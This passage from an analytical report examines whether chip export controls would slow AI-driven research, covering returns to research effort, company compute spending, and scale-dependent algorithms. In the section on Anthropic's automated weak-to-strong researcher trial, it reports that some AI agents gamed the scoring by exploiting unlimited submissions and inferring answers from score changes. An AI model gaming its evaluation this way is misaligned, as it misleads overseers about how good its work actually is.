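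Ho and Whitfill doubt their estimates because papers are a crude measure of research effort and language models have borrowed many ideas from other fields. They also calculate r as if thinking were the only input. If research effort is instead a Cobb-Douglas mix with a weight of two-thirds on compute, which is their guess from company budgets, only the remaining third grows when algorithms improve. On that assumption, the returns fall by two-thirds, to about 0.6 for language models and 0.4 for vision, which is too low for an explosion.

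Davidson and Houlden use much the same method and get 1.2. They start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and double it, because better training makes AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous. They then raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They lower it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get the easy gains that come with each new scale of hardware. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because returns will probably have worsened by the time research is automated.

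Forethought cuts its estimate by a quarter to account for the lack of new experiment compute, while Ho and Whitfill cut theirs by two-thirds. If Forethought made the larger cut and kept its other adjustments, its estimate would be about 0.5. Forethought justifies the smaller cut by arguing that the most important experiments are near-frontier ones, whose number hasn't grown in recent years, so research would lose less than the growth in chips suggests. This is in some tension with Davidson's other argument that researchers might not need near-frontier experiments.

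Tadepalli's newer estimate leaves out experiment compute, so it does not settle the question. In his model, an explosion requires AI to take over research tasks fast enough and also to become cheaper to run fast enough. The returns must exceed 1 for each, and he estimates them at 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading this figure as a probability, and accounting for a shortage of experiments could only lower it. Better data on how fast AI is becoming cheaper to run would remove 45% of his uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other data combined.

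Ho and Whitfill think that more statistics on past progress will add little, and that researchers should run experiments instead. They propose randomly assigning research teams compute budgets of different sizes and measuring how much each team discovers. If teams with few chips did nearly as well as teams with many, that would be direct evidence against a bottleneck. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much past progress came from better data rather than better algorithms. But a test at the largest scale needs as much compute as training a leading model, so only a few companies could run one.

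### How big and how fast

If an explosion did happen, it might still be modest. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that each think 30 times as fast. They guess this would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They then simulate what follows on a fixed stock of chips, sampling from wide ranges for the returns, the parallelisation penalty and the distance to the limits of software.

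| AI progress, at recent rates | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years of recent progress is roughly a thousandfold increase in effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency), which is about the difference between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. The paper expresses little confidence in its exact numbers, and it assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, which rules out a ceiling.

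In his paper on bottlenecks, Davidson allows for a ceiling and gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute would grow 100,000-fold, or by about five years' worth, in less than a year without more hardware. Epoch AI's writers would presumably give a lower probability, but Davidson isn't sure how much he disagrees with them.

### Delays that more researchers can't remove

Trammell's ceiling on how much research effort a developer can use at once rises only as research tools improve, so an explosion also depends on how fast those tools improve. If they improve at least as fast as the automated workforce grows, the explosion happens as in the simpler models. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows, but still faster than the technology as a whole, the explosion is more gradual. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary growth, automation raises the growth rate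 once, and growth then stops accelerating.

Part of the problem is coordination, which may be easier for AIs than for people because a new copy can start with everything the other AIs have learned. Trammell expects a large one-off gain from this. The other part is that some steps in every training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each one. If this became the main limit, a country limited to slower chips would be at a disadvantage even if it had plenty of them.

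Ord points out that if each generation of AI takes some minimum time to produce, progress can't become infinite at a fixed date, the way it does in the simplest equations. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Progress can still be faster than exponential if each generation brings a larger proportional gain than the last. Developers could shorten the time between generations by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though nobody knows how much progress that would allow.

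### What this means for chip controls

The number of chips doesn't appear in any of the three conditions for an explosion. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same result with a different model, in which more compute speeds up progress but doesn't change whether improvement becomes self-sustaining. Whether an explosion happens is therefore a separate question from how much a developer loses when it loses chips. The elasticity σ can determine whether there is an explosion, but it doesn't affect how far research effort falls when a fully automated developer loses a given share of its chips. Someone who expects an explosion can consistently believe that the side with fewer chips would go through it much more slowly.

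Eth and Davidson therefore overstate their case when they say that hardware constraints would be irrelevant to how quickly AI became extremely powerful. A fixed stock of chips wouldn't prevent an explosion, but its size would affect the speed. They are more convincing about rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, which would quickly go out of date because developers could build dangerous models with less and less compute. Governments would need to monitor AI companies' research and test the models those companies use internally.

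Without an explosion, software progress on a fixed stock of chips would eventually slow, and a developer would need a steady supply of new chips to keep up a fast pace. Export controls would then keep working as long as they held, and their effect would build up year after year.

In a fast explosion, the chips already installed would matter most. Epoch AI has measured the world's computing capacity growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, or about 1.8 in six months, while software might improve a thousandfold in those six months. Over such a short time, neither new chips nor a ban on them would make much difference. Controls would matter mainly because of the gap they had already created. If experiments, coordination or training time stretched the explosion over several years, new deliveries would become important again.

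A government that wanted to stop an explosion altogether could not do so with a single cut in chips. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models a company that moves some of its automated researchers to other work, such as safety. Moving a constant share only delays the explosion. At the paper's central values, the company could turn the explosion into ordinary exponential growth only by moving 47% of the researchers by the time AI was ten times as capable as today, and 85% by the time it was a thousand times as capable. Taking away the chips that run those researchers would have the same effect in the equations, so a government would have to keep removing chips as the software improved. Export controls can't do this because they only block new chips.

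## What AI companies' spending and researchers' own estimates show

Only AI companies could directly measure how easily thinking can replace experiments and how much each better model speeds up work on the next. They publish little, so outsiders have tried to infer both from what the companies buy and what their researchers report.

### Inferring the elasticity from prices

Whitfill and Wu collected data up to 2024 on DeepMind (from 2014), OpenAI (from 2016), Anthropic (from 2022) and DeepSeek (from 2023). This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that people did all the thinking in that period.

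Over the decade, computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that wants its research done as cheaply as possible will respond by using more compute per researcher. How much more depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ:

ln(E/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

E is experiment compute, H is the number of staff, w is their pay and r is the price of a unit of compute. If pay rises tenfold relative to the price of compute, a company with an elasticity of 2 will use 100 times as much compute per researcher. With an elasticity of 0.5, it will use only about three times as much, because its researchers couldn't do much with more. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity as the slope of the line that best fits the data and got 2.58, which would make compute and thinking strong substitutes.

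Another version of the estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the latest training run. The number of these a company can run depends on its experiment compute divided by its training compute. Each operation got cheaper, but training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than researchers' pay. As that price rose, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, which suggests that compute is hard to replace. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

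The two results have very different implications for a company with human researchers. If thinking and experiments start out equally important, a fivefold cut in experiments reduces research effort by a factor of 1.8 if the elasticity is 2.58, and by a factor of 5 if it is zero. But in the second version, a company that loses four-fifths of its chips can shrink its training runs by the same proportion and still run as many near-frontier experiments as before, though on smaller and less capable models. Shrinking training runs protects a company much less once AI does the research, because the AI researchers also ran on the lost chips.

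Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods.

| Data or method | Elasticity, raw compute | Elasticity, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Pay predicted from local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

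They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the first column's elasticity of 0.89 would make compute and thinking weak complements rather than substitutes. Both 0.89 and 1.49 are within about one standard error of 1, so the data don't rule out the Cobb-Douglas form that Greenblatt and Forethought use.

Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change the estimate. Adding it changes the estimate enormously, which is a good reason to doubt the first version, but the second also has a serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no records of experiment compute, so they assumed that each company's experiments used a third as much compute as training its released models. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same in every observation. They warn in a footnote that the second estimate "could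 be badly wrong" if the ratio of experiment to training compute has changed a lot.

When experiment compute is a fixed fraction of training compute, training compute appears on both sides of the second equation and cancels out of the estimate of σ. The estimate then depends only on how staff numbers varied with prices among observations with similar training compute, and includes no separate information about how many experiments anyone ran.

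Even perfect records from those years would cover only human researchers, whom the model treats as interchangeable. The records couldn't show whether a much smarter or faster researcher would need fewer experiments.

### How much compute goes to experiments

The assumption of one third comes from a report by The Information, a news site, that OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $3 billion on training compute in 2024. Epoch AI combines the two because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them. The $1 billion was only part of a cost that OpenAI spread over several years, so Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI actually spent $2 billion on research compute, for a total of $5 billion.

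Epoch AI then estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million. The other 90% went to experiments, unreleased models, generating training data and other research. By this count, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development as on final training runs. Whitfill and Wu had assumed a third as much.

If every figure for experiment compute is too low by the same factor, an error of that size moves the line through the data up or down without changing its slope. The estimates go wrong if that factor changes over time, and it has changed since. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, even though the final run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5.

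MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies, published their spending when they listed on the stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. They had expected followers to devote a larger share to final runs, because a company that learns what works from the leaders can skip many experiments. MiniMax's share fits that prediction but Z.ai's doesn't, and the error bars are wide. Most of Z.ai's research and development compute spending didn't go into the models it released, even though it spent only $216 million over a year, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion. Experiments' share of the operations performed could be smaller than their share of spending, because experiments leave chips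 idle more often than final runs do.

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, more than half of its operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. It spent another $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the company's share prospectus that at least 66% of that $8.95 billion went to training, research and internal use of Claude, up from about 51% a year earlier. It estimates that at most 27% went to serving customers.

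These shares limit how far a company could protect its research by turning customers away. If Anthropic lost four-fifths of its chips and stopped serving customers, its compute for training, research and internal use would still fall by a factor of about 3.3. It would also lose the revenue that pays for the chips.

Spending can also show how much compute matters to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard economic result that if a company divides its budget as well as it can, each input's share of spending equals its exponent in the production function. Compute was around 60% of the $9.74 billion that, according to R&D World, Anthropic spent on research and development in the first half of 2026. That share implies an exponent of around 0.6, somewhat more than the 0.5 that Greenblatt assumed. With human researchers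 and a Cobb-Douglas function, a fivefold cut in chips would slow research by a factor of about 2.7 instead of 2.2.

This is a crude estimate, because the 60% includes final training runs and research inference as well as experiments. Anthropic also seems unable to divide its budget as it would like. According to Tom's Hardware, the company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and its customers want more compute than it has. A company in that position would pay more for extra chips than it pays for its current ones, so the current price understates the chips' value to its research. The same shortage would bias Whitfill and Wu's estimates for recent years, because those estimates use market prices.

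### Whether AI progress already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues, who belong to a research group called the Elasticity Institute, ask when AI progress would speed up without more people or chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. By their condition, it happens if three numbers multiplied together come to more than 1:

- the return to research effort (r in the models of a software explosion)
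- the increase in research effort when models become more capable
- the increase in models' capability when algorithms become more efficient

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the last number, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Past models gained about 6.5 points each time training compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). The researchers assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so they set the last number at 6.5.

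The product exceeds 1 only if the middle number is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must raise research effort by at least 15%. For example, if algorithms become twice as efficient, models gain about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, research effort then has to double for the next doubling to come as quickly as the last. Those 4.5 points double research effort if each one adds about 15%, compounded continuously.

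Cunningham and colleagues compared two Anthropic models to estimate the actual effect of a point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies didn't clearly show that AI helped engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by the spring of 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, less than the required 15%. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make the staff nearly 12 times as productive.

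Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high. Engineers' work is also only one input to research, so making it four times as productive raises research effort less than fourfold. If research effort actually doubled, each point added only about 4%.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. The paper's figures for algorithmic progress include a tenfold gain per year. Using this instead of the threefold gain raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But if research effort has lately grown faster than threefold a year because so many AI agents now work on research, the return is lower and the threshold higher. The finding that progress does not yet sustain itself is plausible, but better data on any of the three numbers could overturn it.

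Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Their 9% is an average over more than a year, and the most recent models may well have added more per point than the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Compute for AI researchers

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Coding inference is the part of research inference in which models write and run code for OpenAI's staff. If total research compute doubled in that time, in line with the company's overall growth of about four times a year, its coding agents were using around 200 times as much compute as before.

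The statement gives the share's growth but not its level. A share that grew 100-fold can't have started above 1%, but it could have gone from 0.5% to 50% or from 0.01% to 1%. The growth also doesn't mean that research had become autonomous. OpenAI judged that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much AI companies spend on research inference. The UK AI Security Institute's letter of November 2026 gives a rough idea for OpenAI, whose researchers used agents that would have cost customers about twice the researchers' pay. But running a model costs less than customers pay for it. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers costs Anthropic about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. If OpenAI's costs were similar, its agents would have cost it less than a third of the researchers' pay.

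Research inference would have to grow a lot from there to produce a self-sustaining acceleration, at least according to one of Cunningham and colleagues' formulas. In this formula, the effect of each extra point on research effort equals research inference's share of research and development spending times a number between 0.15 and 0.3, which reflects how many extra copies of a model it takes to match a more capable one. Even at 0.3, research inference would need to take up about half the budget to reach the 15% threshold. The 0.15 to 0.3 range comes from a 2023 study of much older models, so the formula is more useful for deciding what companies should publish than for forecasting.

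AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company with automated research would use only 5–10% of its compute to run the AI researchers. It would use 35% for their experiments and another 20% to generate training data. If this split were optimal, experiments would have an exponent of about 0.64 to 0.78 in Greenblatt's calculation. With his penalty for parallel work, a fivefold cut in chips would then slow fully automated research by a factor of 3.7 to 4.2 instead of 3.3.

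Spending on agents may also hit diminishing returns sooner than spending on people. In July 2026, METR tested how much agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, as they spent more money. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but Cunningham and colleagues report that progress roughly stopped once spending reached the low thousands of dollars per run. Returns to human labour fell much more slowly, and a 1% gain in speed cost about $2,500 in labour. If research inside the companies were like this, losing some research inference would do little harm, because the last few thousand agents would add almost nothing. But the agents' results came from a single run on one narrow task, and newer models may keep finding improvements for longer.

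Companies expect the spending to pay off. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of its business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Models are also getting cheaper. OpenAI's *How GPT-5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) says that its mid-priced model, Terra, matches GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price. If running costs fell as much as prices, the same chips could run twice as many automated researchers of that quality.

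### What researchers report

In the 25 interviews that Field and colleagues held in 2025, compute came up as a possible limit on automated research in 11, and data in five. Some who mentioned compute saw an engineering problem that more investment would solve, while others thought physical limits could prevent explosive growth altogether. One researcher at a leading company saw no limit except perhaps data, and thought data would determine how far self-improvement could go.

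Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can produce any number of ideas. Judgement affects how many chips AI researchers need, because each test of an idea takes compute and those with poor judgement must test more of their ideas.

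Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers have seen progress firsthand, but participants also noted that strong believers tend to join those companies, which need to impress investors.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, not chosen at random, and 25 agreed to talk. One author alone devised the categories for what participants said. The counts show how many people brought up compute, not how much they thought a shortage would slow research. The interviews predate most of the growth in research inference.

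The survey answers collected for AI 2027 are more relevant to the question, because Greenblatt could use them to estimate an exponent on compute. The exponent is 0.43, well below Anthropic's spending share of around 0.6. But few researchers have ever lost four-fifths of their chips, so their answers are informed guesses. The exponent also covers only human researchers.

Reports of how much AI helps vary widely. Technical workers in a METR survey of early 2026 put their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, compared with about four times among Anthropic's staff. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures showing that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. An earlier METR study also found that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down.

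Even if the fourfold gain were exactly right, it couldn't show whether a shortage of experiments will hold automated research back. Suppose thinking and experiments started out equally important and AI quadrupled the amount of thinking. Research effort would rise 1.8-fold at an elasticity of 0.7, the value Erdil and Barnett took from manufacturing, and 2.25-fold at an elasticity of 2. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is compatible with both. The difference becomes large only when AI increases the amount of thinking by much more. With a thousandfold increase, research effort would be close to its ceiling at an elasticity of 0.7, but more than 250 times its starting level at an elasticity of 2.

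Cunningham and colleagues suggest simply asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But doubling one input would raise research effort by 33% at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and by 46% at an elasticity of 2, and few managers could tell those apart. Asking about the loss of four-fifths of their compute would separate the two cases better, since research with human researchers would slow by a factor of 3 at the lower elasticity and 1.9 at the higher. Such a loss is also much closer to what chip controls do.

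## How much computing power new algorithms need

A company that loses most of its chips can still benefit from better algorithms if it can find them using its remaining chips and they work well on those chips. An algorithm can take little compute to discover but still need a great deal to be useful. Chip controls lose most of their effect only if good algorithms need little compute both to discover and to use.

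### How fast algorithms improve

The simplest way to measure growth in algorithmic efficiency is to pick a level of capability, find models that reached it at different dates, and compare how much compute each one took. Some researchers instead fit a statistical model that relates capability to compute and date, and attribute any improvement over time at a fixed level of compute to better software.

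In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated a halving time of eight months, the same as Egan's, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. That is nearly a threefold gain each year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Better algorithms still contributed less to performance over the period than growth in compute did.

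Later estimates are also meant to cover post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates for the whole process, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, published the tenfold figure with Epoch AI as a best guess. His 80% range is twofold to 50-fold.

The range is wide because companies rarely disclose their training compute and benchmarks go out of date too quickly to show long trends. As an example of what can go wrong, Ho notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, efficiency would rise more than 200-million-fold in a year. He also admits that his 2024 study assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time. Companies with more compute may also have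 better software, in which case the true rate could be much lower.

Some of the measured gains come from better data rather than better algorithms, and Ho suspects that most of them do. Distillation, which trains a model on a larger model's outputs, is an extreme case. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with about 3% of its training compute. Such comparisons usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. A developer short of chips can therefore make this kind of gain only if someone with more chips has already trained a stronger model and the developer can get that model's outputs.

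### Improvements that pay off only at scale

At the rate that Ho and colleagues found, efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to work out which inventions were responsible. They built a small, 3.6-million-weight transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models. They then replaced its modern components one at a time with older versions and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy.

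Most of the components made little difference. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, gave a 1.9-fold gain. A newer way of encoding each word's position in a sentence gave a 1.4-fold gain, and better schedules for the speed of learning gave less than 1.05-fold. The gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from four components predicted a 3.4-fold gain, but replacing all four at once made only a 1.3-fold difference. Replacing LSTMs, the standard language models before transformers arrived in 2017, with a modern transformer gave only a 6.3-fold gain. With generous allowances for inventions they hadn't tested, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100-fold.

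They found most of the rest when they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold at about 10^15 operations to 26-fold at about 3 × 10^16. Extending these trends to 2 × 10^23 operations, the compute they estimate for a leading model in 2025, gives a total gain of 21,400-fold over LSTMs. The switch to early transformers gives an 846-fold gain. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data multiplies that by nearly ten, and all the other inventions together multiply it by less than three.

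On this account, much of the apparently steady invention comes from companies training larger models, which get more out of a few old ideas. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the finding as efficiency gains of about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold at small scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats such results as moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic research without also limiting compute would not work, because developers could keep improving their models by running existing algorithms on more chips.

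Improvements of this kind most benefit developers with more chips. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, ten times as much training compute reduced an LSTM's avoidable error by about 14% and a transformer's by about 19%. If two developers both switch from LSTMs to transformers and one has ten times the other's compute, both get better models, but the gap between their models widens even though neither has kept anything secret.

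They also make it harder to catch up. The table shows how long a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute would need to match the leader's current best model if the developer's compute never grew and it learned of every new algorithm immediately.

| Annual gain in efficiency | Where the figure comes from | Time to make up for a tenfold shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess, whole process | 1 year |
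| 3.5-fold | Estimate listed by Cunningham and colleagues, whole process | 1.8 years |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, pre-training | 2.1 years |
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, pre-training at small scale | 5.7 years |

The last row is probably too pessimistic. A Chinese company with a tenth of an American rival's compute would still train models far larger than those in these experiments, so it would get much of the benefit of scale. Cunningham and colleagues also report that the training needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, at a level of ability now considered very low.

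Gundlach and colleagues' total is uncertain because they trained their LSTMs with less than 10^17 operations and extended the trend more than a millionfold. They estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023, but changing the difference between the LSTM and transformer trends by 25% in either direction gave totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. They did no experiments on data or post-training. Ho points out that models improved in the year before he wrote though training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily than scale does. It is fairly safe to conclude that the transformer helps large models more than small ones, but the share of all progress that depends on scale is much less certain.

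### Whether small experiments can find them

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) argues that the most valuable algorithms take a lot of compute to discover as well as to use. He distinguishes compute-independent advances, which help models of every size, from compute-dependent ones, which help small models little or even harm them. A developer with few chips can therefore easily miss compute-dependent advances.

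Josephson's argument draws on *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote. The team added several known improvements to a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million weights. Three compute-independent improvements together gave a 3.5-fold gain. Using earlier papers, the team estimated the gain from compute-dependent advances such as the transformer at 10- to 50-fold or more. Josephson concludes that export controls will slow progress by making major breakthroughs harder to find and confirm, but won't stop it, because smaller improvements will continue. He adds that even DeepSeek, known for working with limited hardware, relied mostly on methods that work best at scale.

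The experiments support only part of this. Ryan Greenblatt noted in a reply under *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* on the forum LessWrong that the only compute-dependent method the team tested is meant to make models cheaper to run, and that the team didn't measure that cost. The 10- to 50-fold figure comes from the literature, so the team did not observe an idea failing in a small model and then succeeding in a large one.

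Gundlach and colleagues' work suggests that small experiments can reveal a good deal. They detected the transformer's steeper improvement by training several small models and comparing how fast each design improved, without having to train a large one. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017. But the researchers already knew which design would win. A company looking for a comparable advance would have to run the same comparison on every plausible candidate.

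The rule for dividing compute between model size and data shows the risk of relying on small tests. Researchers derived an influential version in 2020, partly from models that were too small, and following it meant training on too little data. The error did limited harm at the sizes they had tested but much more in larger models. Researchers corrected it two years later.

Josephson also argues that an experiment can be small by a leading company's standards but beyond most other researchers. One that uses a few hundred H100s, for example, is tiny compared with a final training run. If experiments of that size are enough to recognise a compute-dependent idea, controls would keep such ideas from university groups and small companies but not from a large Chinese developer with tens of thousands of chips.

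### The compute behind past inventions

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied how much compute past discoveries took. He listed 36 pre-training innovations in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. From the papers that introduced each innovation, he estimated the total number of operations in the experiments and the speed of the hardware.

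The original transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and nobody had to train a whole model to check them. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. For example, ZeRO, a method of spreading a model's training over many chips, ran on a system about as fast as 50 H100s.

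Barnett found that a cap of eight H100s per developer would have blocked about half of the 36, as would a cap on total operations equal to the compute used to train GPT-2. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which already have far more hardware than these caps would allow.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right that a few inventions account for most of the gains, a cap's effect on progress depends more on whether it would have blocked those few than on how many innovations it would have blocked overall. A cap of eight H100s would not have blocked the transformer, whose inventors used about 1% of that computing speed. This strengthens Barnett's case, at least for discovery. A developer held to that cap could have invented the transformer but could not have trained anything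 like a modern model with it.

However, his figures leave out a lot of compute. They cover successful, published experiments and omit failed ideas, unpublished tests and most of the later work that confirmed an innovation in larger models. They also omit the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But researchers with fewer chips would probably have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner, so some of the compute actually used was not strictly necessary.

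The computing power used to develop new algorithms is also rising. For innovations that took a significant amount of computation, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware grew about 2.1-fold. Barnett calculates that if these trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s, and suggests that caps at those levels might slow progress. But researchers tend to use whatever chips they have, so rising use doesn't prove that new ideas now require more compute.

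Automation multiplies the number of ideas to test. In Greenblatt and Lifland's example, a company has 2 million H100s and runs 40,000 automated researchers. If each researcher needed eight H100s for experiments, together they would use 320,000, about a sixth of the company's stock. If each needed the 1,000 that Barnett's trend implies for 2028, they would need 40 million, or 20 times what the company has. A chip shortage can therefore slow a research programme that tests tens of thousands of ideas at once, even if a single discovery needs little computing power.

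### Trials with AI researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026 by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, reports a trial in which AI agents did better than people on an open research problem. The team asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The problem resembles one people will face if they have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. Scores run from 0, which means the strong model does no better than the weaker one, to 1, which means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

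Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Their 800 hours of total work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including the compute for their experiments. Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in a year, so a thousand projects like this one would take less than a tenth of that budget. Research of this kind would continue even during a severe chip shortage.

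But the agents had advantages in this comparison. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit as many answers for scoring as they liked. Some agents used the unlimited submissions to try many random starting points and keep the one that scored best by chance, or to work out correct answers from small changes in the score. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems they hadn't used to develop it, so its success didn't come only from exploiting the scoring. Another of their methods worked on the mathematics problems but failed on the coding problems.

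The agents worked with very small models, of about 0.5 billion and 4 billion weights, so each training run took less than two hours. When the team tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's normal training systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they applied the method badly, but they ran no other test at production scale.

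The trial also gives some evidence of the parallelisation penalty. When every agent started with the same instructions, they soon settled on a few approaches and made slower progress. They did much better when each began with a different research direction. Giving agents different starting directions may therefore recover some of what a company loses by running many copies of the same researcher.

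Anthropic also runs a long-standing test in which its models try to speed up the training of an AI model. Given the same time limit, the models now clearly outperform people, according to Fist and colleagues. This skill would be especially useful to a developer short of chips, because faster training gets more out of the same hardware. The result doesn't show how much faster a company's largest training runs could become, since engineers have already spent years optimising those.

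Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has improved training at full scale. It uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program and an automatic test to select the best ones. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve made an important part of Gemini's training software 23% faster on average, without any information about the hardware except how long each version took to run. Google DeepMind reported that this cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

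The two figures imply that this piece of software took up only about 5% of the training time, so training would have been only about 5% shorter even if AlphaEvolve had made it instantaneous. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI research to produce spurts like this, where agents quickly improve the parts that are easy to measure and are then held back by the parts they can't improve. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, for instance, no researcher can make it more than twice as fast. Saving 1% of a huge training bill is well worth it for Google, but the same percentage saving is negligible for a country with a tenth of its rival's chips.

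### Why easy scoring matters

In all three trials, the agents could quickly find out whether an idea had worked. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that AI systems improve themselves most reliably when there is a dependable check on the results, such as a mathematical proof checker or software tests. They do worst when they judge their own work. People still make most of the decisions about which problems to pursue.

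At the frontier, a reliable score may require an experiment close in size to the largest training runs. Researchers chose the trial tasks partly because each attempt took little time and compute. Success on them is therefore weak evidence of how much compute automated researchers would need when only a large experiment can show whether they are right.

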